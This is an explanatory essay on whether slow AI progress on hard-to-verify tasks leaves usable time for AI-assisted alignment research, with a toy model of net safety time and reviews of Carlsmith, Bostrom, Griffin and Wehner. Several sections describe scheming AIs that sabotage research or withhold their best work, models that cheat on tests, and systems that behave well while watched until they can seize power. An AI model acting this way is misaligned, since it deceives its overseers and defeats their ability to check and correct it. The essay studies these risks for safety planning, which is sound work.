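# Does slow AI progress on hard-to-verify tasks buy usable time for alignment research?

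## Fuzzy tasks and AI-assisted alignment research

AI alignment research is aimed at making AI systems reliably do what people intend, even when nobody can check them. Capabilities research is aimed at making the same systems more able, cheaper or faster. AI systems now help with both, but they improve faster on tasks whose results someone can check, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, than on tasks that take judgment, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

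Some people find slow progress on hard-to-verify tasks reassuring. The abilities that most worry safety researchers, above all the ability to carry on AI research without human help, seem to require a good deal of judgment, so slow progress there might delay the danger and leave more time to prepare. But safety research also requires judgment, and many safety researchers have been counting on AI to speed up their work. A year's delay in dangerous AI is worth a lot if AI assistants do good alignment research during that year, and considerably less if the same lack of judgment holds them back too.

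### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024 Jan Leike proposed a spectrum of research tasks running from crisp to fuzzy. He now leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), defines the two ends. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

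Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sorts the work of AI companies along similar lines in Redwood Research's April 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). One of the crispest tasks is writing code that runs a new model architecture faster, given an exact specification. Engineers can check the fast version by running it at small scale beside a slow version they know to be correct and comparing their behavior. Choosing which of several ideas for a better model deserves an expensive experiment is a fuzzy task. Researchers call skill at making such choices and reading the results "research taste".

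Plenty of work falls between easy and hard to verify. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reinforce whatever scores well, needs a large supply of practice environments. Greenblatt points out that it is not easy to verify that an environment is reasonable, even though building one looks like ordinary programming. He is unsure how much harm it would do if a fair share of them were badly flawed.

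Fuzziness need not be a problem by itself. Most people can say whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. The problem is what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment of the output is systematically flawed. Other tasks are hard to verify because checking them is expensive. A change that makes a full-scale training run more efficient has a fairly clear measure of success, for example, but engineers may need very expensive experiments to measure it. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to lumping such different tasks together, and compares the split between easy- and hard-to-verify tasks to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter there expects AI to take over expensive-to-verify tasks much sooner than the other hard-to-verify kinds. That seems right, since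 more money doesn't help when nobody knows how to build the check, and the difference matters for any forecast of delay.

### Why checkable tasks improve faster

Greenblatt's explanation is that a check helps both during a model's development and once the model is at work. During development, the company can turn the check into a reward for reinforcement learning and use it to compare successive versions of the model or training method. At work, the model can write its own test suite, run it, fix what fails and repeat for as long as the budget lasts.

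Iterating against tests makes up for a good deal of bad judgment. Greenblatt set AI agents to work on two very large software projects with an hour or two's worth of initial written guidance. The agents often chose the wrong thing to work on next and tended to consider the work finished before trying the harder improvements, so he had to remind them of their priorities and nudge them to continue. But their poor choices were not catastrophic, because they could always go back to the tests. This approach is vulnerable to errors in the tests, so he suggests having several AIs write separate test sets or having the AI improve its tests as it goes.

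This works only when decent tests are easy to write and take few resources to run, and when the solution can be improved in small steps. Software that depends on intricate algorithms, or on many machines acting at once, is harder to build this way even when the tests are clear, and so is anything that requires a clever idea.

Developers can score some intermediate tasks during training even though the AI cannot easily check its answers while it works, such as exam questions with a withheld answer key. Greenblatt's impression is that progress on these tasks looks much more like progress on hard-to-check work than on tasks the AI can check itself. If so, most of the advantage on checkable tasks comes from the AI testing and fixing its own work, and developers' scoring during training helps much less. This is one practitioner's impression, though he does give a rough number for the advantage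 on checkable tasks. Among checkable software tasks that need little new thinking, he estimates that the ones AIs complete half the time are around twenty times longer than the ones they complete half the time in the task suite of METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do.

He sees substantially slower improvement in taste and judgment. He tentatively suggests that models acquire taste either from reinforcement learning in a particular field or from pretraining, the earlier stage in which they learn to predict large amounts of text. Taste does not currently carry over well from one field to another, so in fields without a good reward signal, progress has to come mostly from pretraining, which he thinks advances two or three times more slowly than AI overall. He also thought that pretraining might move unusually fast in 2026, which could shrink the lag quickly. Because the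 lag results from current training methods, plans should not treat it as permanent.

### Three ways of judging research

"Crisp" and "fuzzy" describe single tasks. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies whole areas of research by how people evaluate the work.

In what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research, evaluators mainly ask whether some crisp quantitative measure improved. In normal science they ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. Those questions are fuzzier, but biology and physics have made clear progress on them, with a lot of agreement among experts. Carlsmith credits this to experiments that can prove an idea wrong and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Fields with less of either do worse. For example, neuroscientists have limited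 access to the living brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

Carlsmith calls research conceptual when people can't rely on experiments or mathematics to check it. His main examples are philosophy and futurism. People think about the question, argue, and come to a view, but nothing then shows them whether they were right. A true answer may exist (a forecast eventually comes true or fails), but it arrives after someone had to rely on the work. Deep thinking doesn't make research conceptual in this sense. Einstein's relativity was a major conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research.

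Most capabilities research is relatively easy to check. For example, when developers train a model to predict internet text, a single number, the cross-entropy loss, measures how badly it predicts. Other capabilities research is normal science, such as deciding which architecture experiment to run next or working out why the last one gave an odd result.

Alignment research ranges from tasks with a measurable target to conceptual work. Researchers trying to reduce how often a model cheats on its tests can measure their progress. Betley and colleagues' 2025 finding that finetuning language models on insecure code made them notably misaligned was normal science, because other researchers could vary the code, repeat the training and look for the same effect. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "overall safety assessment" for an estimate, based on all the available evidence, of how likely it is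 that the next AI system is safe to deploy. Making this estimate is at least partly conceptual, because it requires judging how far results from test models and artificial scenarios apply to a system that nobody has deployed yet.

Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which experiments on models can settle, from conceptual alignment research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Questions can move from the second kind to the first. Theorists wrote about AI systems that deceive their trainers long before any model was capable of it, and researchers can now test some of those hypotheses by experiment. Conceptual work may not be harder for AI to do, since Carlsmith already rates frontier models as better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and the work does not have to wait for slow experiments. But he worries that it is harder to evaluate, because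 even human experts keep disagreeing on conceptual questions, which makes it harder to know what to reward or whom to believe.

A single project usually mixes crisp and fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI agent tries to provoke another model into misbehaving. The agent's task looks crisp, but someone, or some agent, has to decide which misbehaviour to look for, how to build the scenario and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Those decisions affect how strong the evidence from the experiment is.

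### Why laboratories want AI to do alignment research

The case for using AI in alignment research is that people and time are short. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up capabilities research and one in which it speeds up safety research. If the capabilities loop takes off while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labor, he thinks humans will probably run out of time unless developers hold back. The plan is therefore to use AI for both kinds of research.

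In *Musings on the Alignment Problem* on 29 March 2022, Leike named the intermediate goal a minimal viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. The field at the time had more promising ideas than people to pursue them. Leike also noted a drawback. Empirical alignment research involves much the same daily work as other machine learning research, so by the time an AI could contribute much to alignment, it might already be automating capabilities work as well.

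OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind in 2023, when it formed a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Leike discussed the plan in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview. The team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. It planned to first build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then hand it the remaining problems.

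Carlsmith defines the alignment MVP as an AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues for aiming at it partly because building it is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence without the MVP's help, they could also build the MVP, which would then help them do the rest much faster. They might be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence on their own. He allows that humans might keep supervising the AI's research for a long time.

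An AI could have the necessary skill and still not produce good research. It might be scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, a definition that excludes isolated bad behaviour such as cheating on one test. A scheming AI could sabotage the research or hold back its best work. Or the AI might have no hidden objective, but its supervisors might be unable to tell its good research from its bad and so reward whatever looks convincing.

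Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Supervisors might split an evaluation into small pieces, or have two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Carlsmith leaves open how far this can go. He suspects that a huge team of average online gig workers would struggle to assess a new result in string theory, however many AI debates they watched. But the alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, and he expects work at that level to be substantially easier to judge than superhuman work.

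People who agree that AI is slow on fuzzy tasks still disagree about what follows:

- Some expect the slowness to buy real time for safety, because the most dangerous abilities themselves depend on judgment.
- Others think alignment research needs judgment even more than capabilities research does, so the AI help arrives as late as the danger, or later.
- Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-assisted alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no AI is scheming.
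- Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, holds that researchers can measure progress in enough areas of alignment for AI to take on much of the work, and Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic on similar grounds.
- Greenblatt thinks it plausible that very strong performance on checkable tasks alone would substantially speed up AI research, which would leave less of a delay for anyone to use.

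## How much safety work a delay buys

If dangerous AI arrives two years later than expected, alignment researchers get two more calendar years, which is the raw delay. How much more work they finish depends on when AI systems start doing a large share of it, and slow AI progress can postpone that date too. Net safety time is the extra alignment work that a delay allows before dangerous capabilities arrive, minus the work lost because the same delay postponed AI help. It can be several times larger than the raw delay, or negative.

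### A small model

The toy model below is an illustration devised for this question, and none of its numbers come from a published estimate. Suppose that people working with little AI help complete one unit of alignment work a year. At date A, AI help becomes good enough to multiply that pace by m. At date D, dangerous AI arrives. The work finished by then is

S = D + (m − 1) × max(0, D − A)

The first term counts one unit for each year before the danger arrives, which is the work people would have done without AI help. The second term adds m − 1 units for each year that researchers have AI help before the danger arrives. If AI help comes after the danger, the second term is zero.

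Say that AI help arrives in three years, danger arrives in four, and the help makes research ten times faster. Researchers finish three units by themselves and then ten more in the final year, which makes 13. Here is what happens when the dates slip:

| What slips | AI help arrives | Danger arrives | Units of work by then | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 3 | Year 4 | 13 | |
| Both, by 2 years | Year 5 | Year 6 | 15 | +2 |
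| Only danger, by 2 years | Year 3 | Year 6 | 33 | +20 |
| Danger by 2 years, AI help by 3 | Year 6 | Year 6 | 6 | −7 |
| Only AI help, by 2 years | Year 5 | Year 4 | 4 | −9 |

Danger slips by the same two years in three of these cases, and the result ranges from 20 extra units to seven fewer.

If AI help and the danger both arrive two years later, researchers get two more years of ordinary human research but still only one year with AI help. The delay adds a tenth of the work that two more years at the tenfold, AI-assisted pace would add.

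A delay allows the most safety work when it postpones dangerous capabilities without also postponing AI help with safety research. A deliberate pause could do this if developers stopped training more capable systems and kept using the existing ones for safety research. Slow progress on hard-to-verify tasks is different because nobody chooses which abilities it holds back. It would have the same effect only if dangerous capabilities happen to depend more than alignment research does on the judgment AI systems lack.

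### When a delay stops paying

Suppose that danger slips by x years and AI help by y years. As long as AI help still comes first, each year of x adds m units, because it adds a year of AI-assisted research. Each year of y removes m − 1 units, because a year at the fast pace becomes a year at the human pace. The net change is

m × x − (m − 1) × y

The gain is zero when y is m/(m − 1) times x. With a tenfold speed-up, that ratio is about 1.11, so a two-year delay in danger no longer produces a gain once AI help is delayed by more than about 2.2 years. The help can therefore be delayed less than three months longer than the danger. If AI help only doubles the pace, the ratio is 2, and the help can be delayed twice as long as the danger before the gain disappears.

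The loss is limited, though, because once AI help arrives after the danger, there is no AI-assisted time left to lose. The human work remains, including the x years the delay added. So a delay can be a net loss only if it is shorter than the bonus AI help would have provided, which is (m − 1) × (D − A). In the tenfold example the bonus is nine units, so any delay of less than nine years could in principle be a loss. If AI only doubles the pace, the bonus is one unit, and a delay of more than a year is a gain however late the help comes. If AI help was going to arrive after the danger anyway, there is no bonus to lose and every delay is a gain.

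The people most optimistic about AI-assisted alignment research therefore have the most reason to worry about a general slowdown. Someone who doubts that AI will do much for alignment before it becomes dangerous should welcome the extra time.

### The part that stays at human speed

A tenfold speed-up of all alignment work is a strong assumption. AI might speed up coding and experiments a great deal while people still do most of the conceptual work at their old pace. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If 30% of a year's alignment work, measured by the time people now spend, stays at human speed and the rest goes ten times faster, the slow part still takes 0.3 years and the fast part takes 0.07. The whole then takes 0.37 years, which is about 2.7 times faster. Even if AI did the fast part instantly, the whole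 would go only about 3.3 times faster.

If AI speeds up research 2.7 times (m = 2.7) instead of tenfold, the original schedule produces 5.7 units of work instead of 13. If danger arrives two years later and AI help three years later, researchers finish six units at either speed-up. That is slightly more than the 5.7 baseline but seven units less than the baseline of 13, because the delay removes a year of AI-assisted work that would have produced 2.7 units in the first case and ten in the second. Delaying both dates by two years adds two units in either case, which is about 35% more work than the 5.7 baseline and 15% more than the baseline of 13.

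So if the speed-up is weaker, we can be more confident that a delay helps. But a weaker speed-up also means that researchers finish less work on the original schedule and gain less from a delay that postpones only the danger.

The calculation assumes that fast work can't replace slow work, which seems mostly right. If AI produces ten years' worth of experiments in one year, someone still has to choose what the experiments look for and make the overall safety assessment. A car maker who runs a thousand more frontal crash tests still knows very little about whether the brakes fail in the rain. More experiments give the person making the assessment more evidence, but not a better way to combine it.

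Carlsmith thinks that large numbers of automated experiments could improve the methods people use to judge conceptual work. Researchers could, for example, keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. He says such tests are harder to build for philosophy or futurism, where right answers are hard to look up. But if the tests worked, a smaller share of research would be stuck at human speed. Cutting that share from 30% to 15% would raise the overall speed-up from 2.7 to about 4.3.

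### What people can do with human-only years

If both dates slip equally, the whole gain is human research done before strong AI help exists. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord examined when work on reducing existential risk is most valuable. He argued that people see the distant future less clearly than the near future, so work done long in advance may address the wrong risk or the wrong part of it. Others might have done the same work anyway, or later tools might make it easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

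Ord was writing when the median expert in one survey saw a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he was comparing work done decades apart. Research done three or four years before a danger, on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, should suffer much less from nearsightedness. Still, his argument is a good reason not to count every human year as equal, as the toy model does.

He also gave reasons to do some work early. Changing direction is easier at the start. Skills and better organisations are useful for longer when people acquire them sooner. An hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. And some research has serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this last reason, and the business examples he knew of lasted a couple of years at most. If alignment does have such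 chains, human-only years are hard to replace, because adding researchers or copies of an AI at the end can't shorten a chain much.

The model gives a rough sense of how much the choice of activity matters. Suppose researchers spend the two extra years entirely on recruiting and training, then carry on with the original schedule of 13 units. They accomplish more than they would by spending those two years on research if the preparation makes all later work at least 15% more productive. That gain doesn't seem hard to achieve in a small field.

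Getting AI help sooner could be worth even more. Carlsmith lists mundane reasons why a capable AI might still not produce good alignment research. The field is young, so there are few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback, and automating any task well takes a lot of tedious, task-specific effort. People can do much of this work before the AI is ready. With a tenfold speed-up, bringing AI help forward by a year is worth nine units, so a full year of such preparation is worthwhile if it brings the help forward by at least about six weeks. With a speed-up of 2.7, it has to bring the help forward by about seven months, which is much harder to argue for.

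A couple of years of research by humans alone may not be enough to matter. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects that relying on human researchers would take a very large amount of extra time on harder versions of the alignment problem. He expects that raising human intelligence biologically and having the enhanced people solve the problem would take more than a decade. Whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, would avoid the slowness of biological thinking, but he believes it is still quite far off. A two-year delay is far too short for any of these plans, but it is long enough to train people, collect data and build the tools for AI-assisted research. Most of its value seems to come from that preparation.

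### Published models of when to wait

The published model most similar to this one is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom asks when superintelligence would be best for people alive today, counting only their own interests. In the simplest version, they live another 40 years on average without it and about 1,400 with it, because superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then gives them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

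He then assumes that safety work reduces the risk over time while people keep dying of ordinary causes. The best delay is longest when safety progress is intermediate to slow. Very fast progress soon lowers the risk enough that a long wait is unnecessary, and very slow progress lowers it too little to make waiting worthwhile.

In a further version, Bostrom drops the assumption that safety progress is steady. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, progress is moderate because researchers can't study the systems that matter most. Once it exists but before anyone deploys it widely, they can experiment on it and perhaps use it to speed up their work. He assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, then several years at roughly the pre-AGI pace, and very slow progress after that. For many of the settings he tries, the best strategy is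 to get to AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

This is the case in the toy model where dangerous AI is delayed but AI help isn't. The 33 units in that case are probably too generous, because the toy model leaves out the diminishing returns in Bostrom's version, where a third year of AI-assisted work would be worth less than the first. More importantly, a delay from slow progress on fuzzy tasks would mostly lengthen the period before AGI, when his model has safety work progressing at a moderate rate. If he's right about the shape of the curve, extra time in that period would buy relatively little safety work. The later burst of progress might also be smaller than he assumes, because if the first dangerous systems are weak at research judgment, researchers will be able to study them but will get little help from them.

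These conclusions also depend on whose interests count. Carlsmith says that leaving out future generations seems a "morally glaring omission". When the paper appeared on LessWrong as *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic worried that people would quote it loosely as support for acceleration. Someone replied in its defence that they would not endorse its stance all things considered, but that it was worth analysing as one component of a more plausible view.

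Carlsmith also disputes Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years, which implies a 2.5% chance of death a year. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die annually, or 0.75%. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith uses a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. So another year of delay is worth it, roughly, if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for at least the first few years, and concludes that an ideally coordinated world would hold back for several years or more.

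Whether a year of delay is justified depends on how much AI help researchers have during it. Suppose, for simplicity, that risk falls in proportion to work done, and that a year of research with tenfold AI help lowers it by five percentage points. A human-only year then lowers it by half a point. This is enough to justify the delay against Carlsmith's 0.1% annual risk to civilisation, but not against the 0.75% annual risk to people now alive. The five-point reduction from a year with AI help is well above both. Arguments for slowing down are usually about a pause with AI help, and they don't automatically apply to a slowdown that also delays that help.

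### What the model leaves out

The model treats the dates as known, but in practice they are uncertain. Suppose that AI help is equally likely to arrive in year 1 or year 5, with danger in year 4. The average arrival is still year 3. Researchers finish 31 units in one case and four in the other, for an average of 17.5, which is better than the 13 in the original example. But there is now an even chance that they finish only four, and planning around the average date would hide this risk. Bostrom reaches a related conclusion when he adds imperfect safety tests to his model. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and wait if it keeps failing. He adds that this is only valuable if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

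The two dates are also linked. Leike warned that AI that speeds up alignment research may well speed up capabilities research too, which would bring the danger closer. If the year between AI help and danger shrinks to three months, the original 13 units fall to 5.5.

The dangers won't all arrive at once either. Whether a computer break-in succeeded is easy to check, so AI systems could become dangerous hackers on schedule even if slow progress on fuzzy tasks delayed dangers that depend more on judgment, such as AI that can run its own research programme. Suppose the hacking danger still arrives at year 4, but the research danger and AI help with safety work both arrive two years late. Researchers then finish 15 units of safety work before the research danger and only four before the hacking danger. Without the delay they would have finished 13 before either, so the delay gains them two units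 against the research danger and loses them nine against the hacking danger. The wait itself may also be dangerous. Carlsmith and Bostrom both consider it possible that weaker AI will spread the ability to make biological weapons in the meantime, and a delay would leave the world exposed to that for longer.

The value of a delay also depends on whether a partial result is any use. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues on the Alignment Team of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues in a footnote that what matters is whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before AI reaches that level. If solving it takes 14 units, researchers fall just short on the original schedule, and an equal two-year delay lets them finish in time. If it takes 20, the same delay doesn't help for that level of capability, and if it takes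 10, they would have finished without it. Nobody knows the number, so the small gain from an equal delay is best understood as a modestly higher chance of solving alignment in time.

The model counts only alignment research. Carlsmith notes that people could also use the time to prepare for advanced AI more generally, or to strengthen whatever arrangements are holding development back. Legislators and diplomats mostly work at human speed, with or without AI, so they get the full two years even in the case where researchers end up seven units worse off. Governments could also use an equal delay to make a later pause possible. If that pause held off the danger for one year after AI help had arrived, it would add ten units of alignment work, compared with two from the delay itself.

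## The case that alignment research is slowed more than capabilities research

In the toy model with a tenfold speed-up, a delay stops being useful once it postpones AI help only slightly more than it postpones the danger. The delay can therefore fail to help even if AI can do alignment research, as long as that research is somewhat harder to automate than capabilities research, and there are good reasons to think that it is.

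### Safe outcome feedback

Charlie Griffin gives one of the main reasons to think alignment research is slowed more in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, his note to colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. On some tasks, people can try something, see the real result and correct course without risking catastrophe. On many other tasks, they have to choose between safe feedback and direct feedback. A drug company would learn a great deal by giving an untested drug to patients, but the drug could kill them. Testing it on cells in a petri dish is safe, but the cells may not respond the way patients do.

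Capabilities research has many options between these extremes. Griffin imagines a company training an AI to be economically productive. It could reward the AI for raising the value of a virtual trading wallet, then a real one, then the valuation of a whole company by any legal means. Each step makes the feedback more direct and adds financial and legal risk. But the risk rises gradually, and he suspects an irresponsible company could get useful feedback even from the last option.

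Fuzzy tasks get the same feedback indirectly. A document about company culture is hard to score, but a company can watch its profits. A research idea is hard to judge just by looking at it, but good ideas eventually improve a model's benchmark scores. This feedback may be rare and late, because many decisions contribute to each score. Griffin allows for this, but suspects that rare feedback is a problem for alignment research too. He doesn't claim that automating capabilities research is safe, since it could produce a misaligned AI, only that collecting the feedback isn't the dangerous part.

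The most direct test of alignment research would be to deploy a superintelligent AI that might be misaligned and see whether a catastrophe follows. If one did, nobody could correct course. The obvious safe substitute is to have human experts rate the research, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI trained on those ratings learns to produce work that looks good to the experts, possibly with errors that nobody detects.

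A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research similarly argued that developers can ultimately measure capabilities by the revenue AI earns, or later by the world's production of chips and electricity, while people have to rely on their own fallible judgment to assess alignment. The commenter added that capabilities researchers can recover from a failure and try again, and concluded that capabilities research may simply be easier to automate, in which case no amount of effort on automating alignment would remove the difference. Carlsmith replied that he thought this very possible.

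The difference also affects the people who decide whether to deploy a system. A chief executive can see whether a new model earns more money. If a few experts managed to check an entire plan for aligning a superintelligent AI, executives and officials would have to trust them. One reply to Griffin's note compares this to the US Army's position when physicists calculated whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The commenter thought separate experts might vouch for separate parts of a plan, but wouldn't risk the world on that approach.

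This argument applies most strongly to very powerful systems. Developers can find out whether a current model cheats on its tests without risking a catastrophe, and they can probably test fairly safely whether an alignment MVP follows instructions and runs competent experiments. But much of the MVP's research would be about systems more powerful than itself, and nobody can try out those results until such systems exist. So the lack of safe feedback may delay building the MVP only a little and still make its most important work very hard to check.

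### When tests of weaker systems mislead

Researchers can of course test alignment methods on weaker systems and hope that the results carry over. That works in car safety. Companies crash test cars and drive prototypes on quiet roads, and the results are usually a good guide to what happens in traffic. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* makes this comparison and puts most AI research in the same group, because developers can check how well a system turns speech into text, for example, before they build it into a product. It then gives four reasons why alignment is different:

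- If a model seems less deceptive after a change to its training, it may have become more honest or better at hiding its deception. The cyclist Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean for years.
- A model that behaves well while people can shut it down may behave differently once it has the power, as King Lear's daughters did.
- Current models may lack the abilities researchers want to study, so the work is like studying human medicine using only mice.
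- Methods that work on AI systems with roughly human abilities may fail on systems far beyond them.

The problem with the mice gets smaller as models improve, but the King Lear problem doesn't. Cold Takes compares the King Lear problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed engines to turn on emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Regulators could catch this by testing cars on real roads and examining the software. But nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to seize power to see what it does, and researchers still can't read most of what goes on inside a large model.

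These difficulties could compound if AI systems build their own successors. In *leogao's shortform*, a series of forum posts, leogao considers a case where the first AI able to do AI research is much like current models and about as well aligned, an assumption leogao thinks is probably false but worth taking seriously. That AI builds and aligns a successor, which does the same in turn. leogao expects that some model in the chain will be able to build its successor but not align it. Someone can test whether a system is superintelligent by asking it to make a trillion dollars, and success would show enormous ability even if the system hacked a bank to do it. Alignment has no known equivalent test, because a system that only pretends to be aligned could pass the same tests as one that is. Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, similarly argues that automation will speed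 up capabilities more than alignment, and warns of an irreversible alignment failure.

However, leogao adds that capabilities are easy to measure only in the extreme case. Researchers know that companies tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and nobody thinks a model is as capable as someone with a PhD just because it can answer every PhD-level test question. This weakens Griffin's claim that good research ideas eventually show up in benchmarks, because ideas that only make a model better at benchmarks show up too. Capabilities researchers therefore have a smaller advantage than the trillion-dollar test suggests when judging progress from one model to the next.

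### A forecast for ten research areas

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner, a technical governance researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to estimate the order in which ten areas of AI research would become ten times faster than they are today. He doesn't predict dates, but he describes two possible worlds. In one, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030 but alignment research not until 2032, because alignment depends on new ideas and has few clear signals of success. In the other, a shortage of computing power holds capabilities research back until 2032, and researchers have solved key safety problems by then.

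He chose five safety areas:

- interpretability, which is working out what happens inside a model
- alignment theory
- scalable oversight
- AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it
- tests for dangerous capabilities

His five capabilities areas were better pretraining algorithms, better post-training methods, data generation, agent scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work), and the efficiency of training and running models.

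Wehner scored each research area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, giving higher scores where AI should speed up the research more easily, and took a weighted average. Safety research averaged 5.21 and capabilities research 6.45. Agent scaffolding scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04. The two groups overlap, though, since pretraining algorithms, a capabilities area, scored 5.37, below interpretability, AI control and dangerous-capability tests.

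The table below shows how much each factor contributes to the 1.24-point gap, calculated from his scores. Positive numbers favour capabilities research.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Little dependence on computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| More engineering than new insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
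| Little harm from scheming AIs | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |

Clear feedback and computing power have the largest effects, and they nearly cancel out. If safety research had the same feedback scores as capabilities research, the gap between the two would fall to 0.06. Doubling the weight on computing power would reduce it to 0.14. Removing the scheming factor, which matters only if the AIs are scheming, would still leave a gap of 0.94.

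Doubling the weight on feedback instead would widen the gap to 1.88. This change matters most here because people who expect AI to remain weak on hard-to-verify tasks should give feedback more weight than people who expect the weakness to disappear soon. The same assumption that leads people to hope for a long delay therefore also puts safety research further behind in this forecast.

The scores are very subjective. Wehner spent about a week skimming some papers from each area, reading AI-written reports on what researchers do, and giving his own ratings. He then combined these with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own five-eighths of the weight. He had a little more evidence for two factors, using the number of papers on Google Scholar for data and an AI model's ratings of ten papers per area for insight. But it is hard to judge precisely how difficult it is to verify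 progress in alignment theory, and a different week's work could easily have produced scores a point or two higher or lower.

Wehner says his conclusions are sensitive to the weights, which he is uncertain about. He also leaves out how easily researchers can split up the work and how much of it has to wait for people. All the areas might speed up at nearly the same time, and then their order would hardly matter. The scores don't show whether a gap of 1.24 points means a lag of three months or three years. One commenter pointed out that his capabilities areas are all based on today's language models and leave out breakthroughs like the transformer, the architecture behind those models. Such breakthroughs need more insight and less routine engineering. Wehner agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if the path to AGI ran through new approaches.

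The forecast isn't independent evidence for Griffin's argument, because Wehner built in the assumption that safety research gets worse feedback than capabilities research. It is more useful for showing what someone would have to believe to reject the conclusion. They would have to think that computing power limits capabilities research much more than Wehner assumed, or that feedback on safety research is better than he assumed or could improve.

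### Learning from one model to the next

Griffin says that views of his argument may depend on how much current alignment work applies to superhuman AI and on how smoothly models improve. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, its failures are likely to be small enough to survive, and developers can learn from them before building the next one. Alignment research would then have a form of safe outcome feedback.

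One reply to his note says that progress has been rapid but very continuous so far, and that the gaps between models are shrinking as companies release them more often. A comment on *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, a forum post about whether AI capabilities might suddenly outrun alignment, describes how gradual progress could help. Developers learn something from each generation and add whatever they find missing to the training data or to the document that describes how the model should behave, so they never have to take too big a leap. The commenter is optimistic overall but warns that the argument could fail if AI systems improve themselves, especially without a person involved.

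That exception covers much of what people worry about. When AI speeds up capabilities research, models can still improve in small steps, but the steps come faster, so people have less time to notice a failure, understand it and fix it. If a generation lasts a month instead of a year, people may not learn the lessons from one generation until the next is already in use. AI help with alignment research could shorten the learning time too, but only if it keeps up with the faster pace of capabilities research, and whether it will is in dispute.

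Smooth progress in capabilities doesn't guarantee smooth changes in behaviour. At some point an AI might become able to take control, and a scheming AI could behave well until then, so developers would see a long series of reassuring results. I expect continuity to help a lot with ordinary failures, such as models that flatter users or cheat on tests, but only a little with a model that hides its intentions.

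The outlook for alignment is somewhat better if the first AIs to do research resemble current models. leogao used to dismiss work on aligning today's models but now considers it fairly important in that scenario, because it directly helps to align the first AI in a chain where each AI aligns its successor. Humans would then hand the rest of the work to a system they had studied closely. It might still be unable to align its successor, but they would have better reasons to think it was trying to.

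### Quick experiments and mediocre work

Alignment researchers have also never been able to run the most direct test. To see whether an AI behaves well only until it can take over, they would have to let it gain enough power and watch. They developed substitutes instead, and a commenter on Wehner's forecast noted that many of these take minutes or hours. Capabilities researchers may have to run longer and longer tests as their models take on longer tasks, which would also slow them down.

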